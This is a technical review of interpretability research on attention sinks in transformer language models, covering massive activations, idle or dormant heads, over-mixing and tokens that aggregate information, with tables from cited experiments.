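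The first token reliably lines up with s because it attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which moves it towards s. Sun and colleagues tested seven models by placing every token in the vocabulary at the first position. In each model, more than 98% of tokens developed massive activations there. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had probably changed little during training.

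The massive activations then persist because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer creates them, and the block in layer 31 of 32 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The layers in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those dimensions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards.

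Before each attention layer, the model rescales every residual-stream vector to a standard length. This makes the vectors of different tokens with massive activations nearly identical. In an invented example with four dimensions, two such tokens have large values in the first two:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A before rescaling | 1,000 | 500 | 3 | −2 |
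| Token B before rescaling | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1 | 4 |
| Token A after rescaling | 1.789 | 0.894 | 0.005 | −0.004 |
| Token B after rescaling | 1.789 | 0.894 | −0.001 | 0.004 |

Dimensions 3 and 4, which distinguished the tokens, have almost disappeared, so the tokens' keys in any given head will be nearly the same whatever the text.

A stripe appears in heads whose queries align better with this constant key than with ordinary keys. In other heads, the queries are no closer to the constant key than to ordinary ones, and attention depends more on the content of the text. Sun and colleagues plot the queries and keys of one head of each kind in two dimensions. Such plots can distort distances, but the alignment they show agrees with the angles that Gu and colleagues measured.

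### Can massive activations and sinks be separated?

To find out whether sinks need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with only queries and keys rescaled at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
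| Rescaling replaced by a function that limits each dimension separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The three changes to rescaling greatly reduced massive activations and left sinks about as common as before, or more common. When the training loss excluded the early positions, massive activations grew tenfold but sinks became rare. Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread sinks.

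The evidence that sinks do not need massive activations is the stronger half of this result. Sun and colleagues report measuring all sink ratios on texts of 64 tokens. A model trained with loss only on positions from 1,024 onwards never learned to make predictions in such short texts, so its sink ratio may not be low on the long texts it was trained on.

Making the heads smaller lowered both measures. Sun and colleagues argue that small heads have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. Gates that let a head scale down its own output also lowered both measures. The type of feed-forward block mattered less. Both phenomena appeared even in a model with only attention layers, although its largest activation, 637, must have built up over several layers.

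Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues got a different result with an already trained model, Llama-3-8B. When they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the residual stream at BOS, the massive activations disappeared and the sink rate stayed at zero in every layer.

The two results are compatible. The heads of Llama-3-8B learned queries that match the key produced by its massive activations, so removing the activations also removes the match. A model that never had massive activations can learn another way to make the first token's key stand out. Sun and colleagues found stripes on the first token in the model with limited dimensions, but did not identify how the model produces them.

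### Does the stripe depend on position encoding?

Gu and colleagues trained their small models with six ways of handling position, including RoPE, learned embeddings and no position encoding. Sinks appeared in every model, with rates from 18.18% for RoPE to 35.53% for an older relative encoding. The model without position encoding had a rate of 20.35%, so the causal mask seems to be enough for a model to identify the first token.

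Texts made of one repeated token show that position encoding affects how a model identifies the first token. In models with RoPE or no position encoding, all value vectors in such a text are identical, so averaging them changes nothing, and the first token's output is the same as every other token's. On these texts, the sink rate of Llama-3-8B, which uses RoPE, fell from 99.02% to zero. GPT-2 XL's fell only from 77.00% to 62.28%, because its position embeddings still distinguish the first token.

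*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between Llama 2 and GPT-2. Bloom, whose position encoding also depends only on distance, lost its sink as well.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how GPT-2 small uses this position information. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, b_Q, to every query in a head. The logit for attending to token j therefore contains the term

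b_Q·(W_K x_j)

The dot product of the query bias b_Q with a token's key is the same for every attending token, so a large value at the first token produces a vertical stripe directly. The value is large there because the first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position embedding into massive activations in three dimensions, and W_K maps these to a key that points in a similar direction to b_Q.

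Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, averaged over layers 4 to 11:

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position embedding with the second | 0.017 |
| Set all query biases b_Q to zero | 0.251 |
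| Swap the first two positions' processed position signals | 0.035 |
| Swap their unprocessed position embeddings at the same point | 0.557 |
| Remove W_K's input from the three dimensions | 0.367 |
| Remove its input from three random dimensions | 0.563 |

The first token's position embedding is essential to the sink, but the token's identity makes almost no difference. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the position signal only after the feed-forward block has processed it. Almost half of the attention remains without the query biases, so something else must contribute. The measure covers only the first token, so a low value could mean either that the sink vanished or that it moved to another position.

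Llama models have no position embeddings to process in this way, and many models without query biases still have strong sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that training builds a sink from whatever components are available, and they cite a proof that some tasks require a sink.

### Sinks on other tokens

Full stops, line breaks and other delimiters can also become sinks, though which ones do varies between models. Sun and colleagues explain these sinks by the same process as first-token sinks. The embeddings of some delimiters line up with the learned factors the model uses to rescale its vectors, so these tokens have unusually large inputs to the first attention layers. In many heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, so their attention outputs, like the first token's, contain little from other tokens. The same feed-forward block then amplifies these outputs.

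Which token becomes the sink also depends on the training text. Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training passage with a random one, and the sink stayed on the first token, with a rate of 27.03%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, where the rate was 14.08%, compared with 1.98% on the first. It is not obvious why randomizing two tokens moves the sink when randomizing one does not, but the result shows that training can produce a sink at a position other than the first.

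The attention sink forms more predictably on a token that is always the same. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in the second or third position of every training passage, the sink formed there. Fu and colleagues tried later positions and found that the sink returned to the first token when the fixed token was at about position 16 or later. Only the first 15 tokens cannot attend to a fixed token at position 16, and they are a small part of a long passage, so this restriction does not fully explain the return.

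These experiments suggest an explanation for the stripes in BERT, which has no causal mask to distinguish the first token. CLS and SEP have the same embeddings in every input, and all tokens can attend to them, so heads could easily learn to attend to them. The evidence is indirect because all the models with a fixed token had causal masks.

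## Is a head idle when it attends to such a token?

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can get almost the same result by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The resulting near-zero update is called a no-op ("no operation"). According to the no-op hypothesis, a vertical stripe appears where a head has nothing useful to add.

Some definitions of an attention sink assume that a head is idle when it attends to one. In their survey, Su and colleagues call a token an attention sink only if it receives heavy attention and carries little information. Under Gu and colleagues' broader definition, whether the heads are idle is an open question.

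### Separator tokens in BERT

Clark and colleagues proposed the hypothesis to explain why BERT's middle layers give more than half of their attention to SEP. They first considered whether SEP collects information about its segment for other tokens to read. If it did, SEP should attend to many tokens in the segment, but it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other SEP. This is good evidence against collection in the layers where the pattern holds, though SEP could have collected information in earlier layers.

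They also looked at what heads with a known function do when that function doesn't apply. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. Words that are not nouns have no such verb and mostly attend to SEP.

Their third piece of evidence comes from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's prediction loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. The formula for a head's output suggests why. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i, then

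∂L/∂A_ij = g_i · v_j

The gradient is small if the value vector v_j is short, as the no-op hypothesis requires. But it is also small if later layers don't use the head's output at position i, or if v_j points in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. The small gradient therefore supports the hypothesis but doesn't show that SEP's value vector is close to zero.

### Weighting attention by vector length

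Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each attended token's contribution to a head's output. They multiplied the token's attention weight by the length of its vector after applying both W_V and W_O.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on SEP, whose vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 on a noun, whose vector has length 1. SEP contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the noun contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is slightly more, although the attention map shows a strong stripe on SEP. The output has length at most 0.19, compared with 1 if the head had attended only to the noun.

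Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. SEP, CLS, full stops and commas received large weights but generally made small contributions. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP, so its vector tends to be shortest where it receives the most attention. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

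Full stops and commas may have short vectors partly because they are among the most common tokens, not because heads attending to them are idle. Common words in BERT generally had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The strong negative correlation for SEP is better evidence for the no-op hypothesis, because it compares SEP with itself across heads and texts.

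A short vector could still matter if later layers are very sensitive to its direction. The small gradients that Clark and colleagues found make this less likely for SEP.

### Heads that are active on only some inputs

If a stripe marks idleness, some heads should have one on certain inputs and do something useful on others. One example is the first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al.) plots the lengths of this head's value vectors, and BOS has the shortest while the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and a small one elsewhere.

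Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, produced the same behavior in a transformer with one layer and one head. They trained it on artificial sequences in which each character usually depends only on the one before it. The exceptions are the characters that follow a trigger, which is "t", "e" or a space. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "at" is followed by another "a".

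The trained head attends to the previous character at triggers. Everywhere else, it attends mostly to BOS, which has the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model could no longer copy, but its predictions after other characters did not get worse, because the feed-forward block was making them without the head.

They then found a similar head in Llama 2 7B, head 25 in layer 16. It attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, but its attention is much more varied on GitHub code. Setting its value vectors to zero considerably worsened the model's predictions on code but barely affected them on Wikipedia.

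This is stronger evidence than attention maps or vector lengths, because the intervention shows what the model loses without the head. However, it covers only one head, which Guo and colleagues chose because it is easy to interpret when the head is active. They report that the activity of many other heads also depends on context. Calling such a head "dormant" therefore makes sense only for a particular kind of text, or even a particular token.

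### What does removing idle heads cost?

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on a larger scale, using 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For each input, they scored every head for signs of inactivity and zeroed the outputs of the heads that looked most inactive.

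One of their 12 scores was average attention to the first token. The others included the average length of the head's output, measured on its own or relative to other heads in the same layer. The table gives the largest share of heads that they could disable while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, for some of the models:

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
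|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The best other score was usually the length of the head's output relative to its layer. The comparison favors the second column because it takes the best of 11 scores for each model, but the gap is large in most models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that some heads look dormant on the attention map but still have a real output. That would happen if the first token's value vector is not small enough in those heads, or if the rest of their attention does something useful.

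The figures for OLMo-2 are weaker evidence about stripes than they seem. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, the researchers had to lower the cutoff for first-token attention to 0.077. About 85% of the model's heads therefore gave the first token less than 8% of their attention. The score must often have selected heads without a strong stripe, so disabling them did not test the no-op hypothesis.

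In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, when each score selected about a tenth of the heads, fewer than a fifth of those selected for short outputs were also among those with the most attention to the first token. This low overlap does not mean that heads with short outputs lack stripes, because strong stripes are so common in this model that the top tenth must leave out many heads that have one.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* ranks heads by their attention to BOS on MMLU and permanently removes the highest-ranked ones. According to *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026), this had a negligible effect on MMLU accuracy in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. That seems to support the no-op hypothesis more than the 1.01% figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does, but *Garbage Attention* selects heads once, while the method behind the 1.01% figure selects them again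 for every input. The effect on accuracy also depends on how many heads are removed.

Removing whole attention layers is much riskier. Removing an eighth of Gemma-3-4B means removing either four complete blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, or 23 of its 34 attention layers. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* found that removing the 23 attention layers did far more damage, although it used the same BOS-based ranking for both. A layer can have strong stripes and still contain heads that the model needs.

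Other heads may compensate, and MMLU tests only some of a model's abilities. The head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2 would look dispensable on a test made of encyclopedia text, although the model needs it for code.

### Does switching off require a sink?

Guo and colleagues propose that strong attention to a token and a short value vector reinforce each other during training. Once the feed-forward block can predict the next character, anything the head copies from ordinary tokens makes the prediction worse. Training therefore shifts attention towards the token whose value vector worsens the prediction least. As that token receives more attention, its value vector disturbs more predictions, so training shortens the vector.

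In a simplified version of the small model, if BOS has a small, constant value vector, its attention logit eventually grows like ½ log t, where t is training time, so the sink keeps getting stronger, but more and more slowly. In the full one-layer model, prediction errors were close to their minimum after about 1,000 steps, but the logit continued to grow until about step 100,000.

OLMo-7B, an open language model with published training checkpoints, developed similarly. In layer 24, the first token and the full stops together came to receive 90% to 100% of the attention, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This result comes from one short prompt.

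In the simplified model, however, an equally good solution has no strong sink. Instead, the value vector of BOS cancels whatever the head adds from the other tokens. This works because the analysis assumes that every text contains the same number of each character. In real texts, the other tokens vary, so a fixed vector cannot always cancel their contribution.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task he analyzes, each sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token except BOS carries a random number. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the numbers so far, including the trigger's own. At every other position, it must output zero.

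Suppose each token carries one number, and the sequence is BOS, 2, 6 and a trigger carrying 4. The correct output is (2 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 4 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose the token carrying 6 gives 0.8 of its attention to BOS and 0.1 each to 2 and 6. If BOS has a value of zero, the output is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 instead of 0.

The model has only a few ways to correct this. Giving BOS a value of −1 would cancel the 0.8, but the output would still be 0.4 if the numbers were 3 and 9. Making the values of ordinary tokens close to zero would also help, but then the model couldn't compute their average at the trigger. The remaining option is to give BOS nearly all the attention.

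Ran-Milo proves this for any one-layer softmax model that solves the task accurately enough. With probability arbitrarily close to 1, every non-trigger position must give BOS a share of its attention that is also arbitrarily close to 1. For models with several layers, he proves only that at least one layer must have such a sink at some non-trigger position after BOS.

ReLU attention avoids the problem because its weights don't have to sum to one. It replaces negative scores with zero and keeps positive ones, here divided by the number of tokens after BOS. At non-trigger positions, all scores can be zero or negative, so the output is exactly zero. At the trigger, equal positive scores for all tokens except BOS produce the average. Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer ReLU model can solve the task perfectly without attending to BOS at non-trigger positions.

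His experiments, on 16-token sequences, agree with the theorems. The one-layer softmax model gave BOS nearly all its attention at every position except the trigger, while the ReLU model gave it almost none and was about as accurate. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none. Guo and colleagues had already found that ReLU attention prevents sinks on their copying task.

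The proofs apply to models made only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. They also don't show how many heads in a language model perform this kind of task, although the apostrophe head clearly resembles one that does.

The theorem also requires the default output to be zero. The same reasoning suggests that a head would still need a sink if its default output were another fixed vector, but the sink's value vector would then not be small. So even a sink that a task requires may not be a no-op.

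### Why might idle heads be useful?

The no-op hypothesis does not explain why large models have so many idle heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that these heads protect the model from over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing can make their vectors nearly identical. All the vectors may approach their average in a very deep model, and the vectors of two identical tokens at the end of a very long text may become almost indistinguishable. Attending to a token with a short value vector limits the mixing because it leaves the residual stream mostly unchanged.

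The paper measures mixing by how strongly a change to token i at the input affects token j after L layers. It proves an upper limit on this effect:

|∂x_j^(L) / ∂x_i^(0)| ≤ C^L Σ_paths Π_ℓ ā^(ℓ)

The sum runs over all routes by which a change can travel from i to j. For each step of a route, ā is the total attention weight across heads, with an extra term if the change stays at the same position. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

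If a layer has one head and a token gives 80% of its attention to BOS, the other tokens share the remaining 20%. A change that passes from token to token through two such layers is scaled by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, apart from any amplification. Sinks therefore lower the limit, but the actual effect could be well below it with or without sinks. The formula also ignores how changing a token can alter the attention weights.

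The paper expects stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because both involve more mixing. It tested the first prediction on the Llama 3.1 family, using 170 prompts and its strict sink threshold of 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads that count as sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

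The paper also reports that almost 80% of all attention in the 405B model goes to BOS in a typical prompt. The 78.29% figure is instead the share of heads above the threshold. Neither figure determines the other. For example, if 78.29% of heads each gave BOS 0.8 of their attention and the rest gave it none, BOS would receive about 63% of all attention.

The increase with size fits the prediction, but three models are too few to separate the effect of depth from the effects of the number of heads or other differences. The paper tests the second prediction with models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens but with texts of a different length. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token texts and became much more common with longer texts, before levelling off. The models' validation losses were comparable.

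Idle heads could produce the same trend even if over-mixing were not a problem. In a longer text, an idle head has more irrelevant tokens to avoid, so it needs a stronger sink to keep its output small.

*One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the over-mixing explanation to diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. These models have no causal mask, and their sinks move from step to step. In one such model, LLaDA, the value vectors of sink tokens had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. In another, Dream, the average lengths were 3.15 and 7.79.

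The value vectors of these sinks are shorter than usual but not close to zero. If a head in LLaDA gave 0.9 of its attention to a sink whose value vector had the average length for sinks, the sink's contribution would have a length of about 2.1, and that of all the other tokens together at most about 0.8. The sink would then supply most of the head's output, so the head would hardly be idle. Because these lengths are averages, the sink's value vector could still be nearly zero in some heads.

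*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* also tested the effect of a sink directly in Gemma 7B. It replaced one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how much the vectors at all positions and layers changed. Without BOS, the change spread much more and the attention maps were smoother. In a separate test, removing BOS brought the final-layer vectors closer to their average, with a larger effect in longer prompts.

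These results are what the over-mixing explanation predicts, but removing BOS may disrupt the model in other ways. The paper's own training experiments show how serious this can be. They use 120-million-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, some with BOS always at the start of the training text. In some, tokens can attend only within their own document. The sink rates use the usual threshold of 0.3:

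| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS always first | with BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No BOS | without BOS | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first, attention within documents | with BOS | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| BOS always first, attention within documents | without BOS | 0.00% | 7.78 |
| No BOS, attention within documents | without BOS | 28.23% | 2.67 |

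When a model was trained with BOS always first, removing BOS eliminated the sink and made the model's predictions far worse. If Gemma depends on BOS in a similar way, the perturbation test compares a working model with a badly damaged one. A change might spread further in the damaged model for reasons other than the extra mixing that a sink normally prevents.

The two models with attention within documents also had the same loss on their usual inputs, 2.67, although one had a sink rate of 28.23% and the other 90.56%. So in models of this size, having first-token sinks in many more heads did not improve predictions. The model with the lower rate may use other tokens as sinks, which this measure would not count, and larger models may need to limit mixing more.

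## Do heavily attended tokens gather information and pass it on?

A vertical stripe could also mark an aggregator token, which collects information from a stretch of text so that later tokens can read it from that one position instead of from every word. A token is an aggregator only if the mask lets it attend to the content, its vector changes with the content, later tokens read from it, and the model does worse when an experimenter blocks either the collecting or the reading.

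A stripe shows only that later tokens attend to the position. For example, BERT's SEP token has a strong stripe in some layers, but Clark and colleagues rejected the idea that the token collects information in those layers.

### The first token can't summarize what follows

In a GPT-style model, the first token attends only to itself, and the feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. So in every layer, the first token's vector depends only on that token. If the token is BOS, the vector is the same for every text. If it is an ordinary word, the vector can carry information about that word but not about the rest of the text.

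The attention weights on BOS can still vary with the text because they also depend on the attending tokens' queries. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia 410M attend to BOS more on some prompts than on others. Any information in that variation comes from the attending token, which already has it.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *BOS Summary*. They then lift the mask for BOS in one layer while the model reads the prompt, so that BOS can attend to the whole prompt. All other tokens keep the usual mask.

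To test whether BOS now held information about the prompt, they compared each prompt's BOS vector with the average vector of the other tokens in each of 500 prompts. The closest average came from the same prompt up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Both models process images and text. Without the change, the BOS vector hardly varied between prompts.

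The change also improved many answers. When told to think step by step, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.86% on four text tasks with the change and 56.20% without it. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and task, using a tenth of the data. The gain may come from the information in BOS, or from the drop in attention to BOS that the change also caused, which was 2 percentage points in Llama and 52 in Qwen3-VL. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

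### What "compression" means in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call their three-phase account "Mix-Compress-Refine", and the compression coincides with strong sinks on BOS. The name might suggest that the model packs the text into BOS, but their definition of compression is different. They stack the vectors of all tokens in one layer as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on. The share p_j of the total squared length that lies along direction j is σ_j² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Compression means that the entropy of these shares is low:

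H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

They prove that the massive activations on BOS lead to low entropy. If M is the squared length of the BOS vector and R is the total squared length of all the others, then

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with BOS.

Suppose the BOS vector has length 1,000 and 99 other tokens have vectors of length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900. Even if α is zero, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total, and the entropy is at most about 0.14 bits, compared with 6.6 bits if 100 directions had equal shares. The other 99 vectors could still be just as varied. The theorem therefore describes the effect of one very long vector on the matrix and does not imply that information from the text has moved into BOS.

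The entropy measure depends heavily on the BOS token. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activations from Llama-3-8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

They describe attention to BOS in the middle layers as an approximate no-op that stops tokens from mixing, which is compatible with the causal mask. They also suggest that a few dominant directions preserve high-level context and discard redundancies. The low entropy is weak evidence for this, because the most dominant direction is the BOS direction, which is the same for every text. Computing the entropy without the BOS row would be a more direct test.

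*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) later summarizes the theory slightly differently, saying that the middle phase filters out useless information and that attention entropy rises suddenly at the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe attention in the last phase as local, which would normally mean low attention entropy.

PyramidKV found that attention in a Llama model becomes more concentrated with depth. This pattern does not show that tokens gather information either, because attention weights do not measure what the attended tokens hold.

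### Label words in a prompt

The causal mask lets tokens further into the text attend to earlier ones, so they could gather information from them. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that contain solved examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", and end with a new review and "Sentiment:". They proposed that each label word, such as "Positive", collects information about its example in early layers, and that the final token reads from the label words in later layers.

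For their first evidence, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the weight matters to the prediction. In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, attention from label words to earlier text scored high in the early layers, and attention from the final token to the label words scored highest in the later layers.

They then prevented label words from attending to any earlier token, either in the first five layers or in the last five, and did the same to randomly chosen words as a control. They tested GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J on four classification tasks. Blocking the label words in the first five layers changed the predictions considerably, while blocking them in the last five, or blocking random words, had little effect.

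The contrast between early and late layers is partly inevitable. In the last layer, a change at a label word cannot affect the prediction, because no later layer can carry it to the final token. The comparison with random words in the first five layers is more informative.

However, blocking also hides the preceding token from the label word, and induction heads may need that information. If a previous-token head has marked "Positive" as preceded by a colon, an induction head at the final colon can find "Positive". The block would remove this mark even if the label word had collected nothing from the review.

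One of the published examples fits this alternative. For a news article about world affairs, the intact GPT model's five most likely next words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". When the label words were blocked in the first five layers, the top five became a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A", but "World" was still the most likely of the four labels. In this case, the blocking may have disrupted the model's prediction that a label should come next, but not its prediction of which label was correct.

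Another experiment tests more directly what the label words hold. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the full examples and stored the vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:" in every layer. They then gave the model these vectors in place of the examples. For comparison, they gave it only the text of the same words, or the vectors of the formatting words and some randomly chosen other words. The table shows how often the model chose the same label as with the full examples, and how often it was correct:

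| What the model receives | GPT2-XL: same label | GPT2-XL: correct | GPT-J: same label | GPT-J: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 100% | 51.90% | 100% | 56.82% |
| Vectors of label and formatting words | 79.47% | 45.04% | 89.06% | 55.59% |
| Text of label and formatting words | 51.05% | 38.77% | 53.45% | 40.83% |
| Vectors of formatting and random words (best of 20 sets) | 57.52% | 41.72% | 71.10% | 52.34% |

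The second and third rows use the same words, so the large gap between them is good evidence that the stored vectors contain information from the rest of the examples. But the label words do not hold all of it. Their vectors were not enough without those of the formatting words, and in GPT-J the best set of random words came within about three points in accuracy.

The evidence that the model reads gathered information from label words is weaker. In later layers, the label that receives more attention from the final token tends to be the one the model predicts, with an area under the ROC curve close to 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues also trained a multiplier for the attention to each label word, which raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.90% to 68.64%. Attention to label words therefore affects the answer, but it would also do so if the model only copied the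 label it attended to most.

### Sentiment stored at commas and full stops

Punctuation is a cleaner test than label words because a comma has no sentiment of its own to copy. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with a phrase such as "John feels very". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous".

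Several heads that contributed to the answer attended mainly to the comma at the end of the phrase about John, such as "John hates parties,". This remained true when the researchers weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, so the heads were not merely placing attention where it would have little effect.

To measure what the commas contribute, they replaced value vectors with those from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention maps fixed so that the model could not compensate by attending elsewhere. Replacing the vectors of the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas by 37%.

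The commas are the same token in both stories, so any difference between their vectors must come from the preceding text. The effect on the answer shows that later tokens use this information. Commas in these stories therefore meet all the conditions for an aggregator token, although the words themselves contribute about as much.

The balance changed with distance. When the researchers used full stops instead of commas and inserted irrelevant text after each phrase, the full stops became more important relative to the phrases:

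| Irrelevant tokens after the phrase | Effect of full stops divided by effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

Tigges and colleagues suggest that such summaries may matter more in longer texts. The table shows a clear trend, but only over 22 extra tokens in one kind of story.

Another test used real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Sentiment in these models lies mostly along a single direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only from commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

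Commas therefore account for almost half of the loss in accuracy, but only about a quarter of the drop in logit difference (18%, compared with 71% for all tokens). Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it can exaggerate a moderate effect. Neither baseline removes sentiment from an equal number of ordinary words, so the result does not show that commas hold more of it than other tokens.

The collecting token can also be an ordinary word. Tigges and colleagues traced nine heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some heads move the sentiment to the second "movie", and later heads read it from that token as well as from "incredible" and "enjoyed".

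These findings seem to conflict with the survey by Su and colleagues, which lists strong delimiters among the uninformative tokens that become sinks. Both can be right if they describe different heads or models. For example, a full stop may have a short value vector in one head and a long, informative one in another.

### Separators that pass on a constant

A token in the middle of a text can also influence later tokens without collecting information first. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) describe a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, tags them by adding the same large vector to each, and releases them into the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag.

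They illustrate it with a two-layer model that must average the numbers after a separator and ignore those before it. Each number token has two coordinates, the number itself and a tag that starts at −1. The separator has 0 and a large negative tag, here −100. In the first layer, every token after the separator attends almost entirely to it, and the value matrix turns its −100 into +100. The model adds this to the token's own tag of −1:

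| | 9 | 5 | SEP | 3 | 8 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag before the first layer | −1 | −1 | −100 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tag after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Attention from the last token in the second layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last token then gathers the three tagged numbers, averages them and outputs 5. The separator is not an aggregator token, because its own vector would be the same whatever numbers surrounded it. It passes later tokens a constant, which marks them only as coming after the separator.

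According to the abstract, averaging makes this mechanism necessary. But the main theorem shows only that a particular choice of weights solves the task as the tag becomes very large, whereas Ran-Milo's theorem about triggers does prove necessity.

Most of the evidence from real models comes from Phi-3 Medium. In head 6 of layer 3, Zhang and colleagues found two sinks, and the head's outputs formed two groups according to which sink each token attended to. Similar groups were visible in layer 17, but the tokens that attend to the second sink also come later in the text, so the grouping in layer 17 could have other causes.

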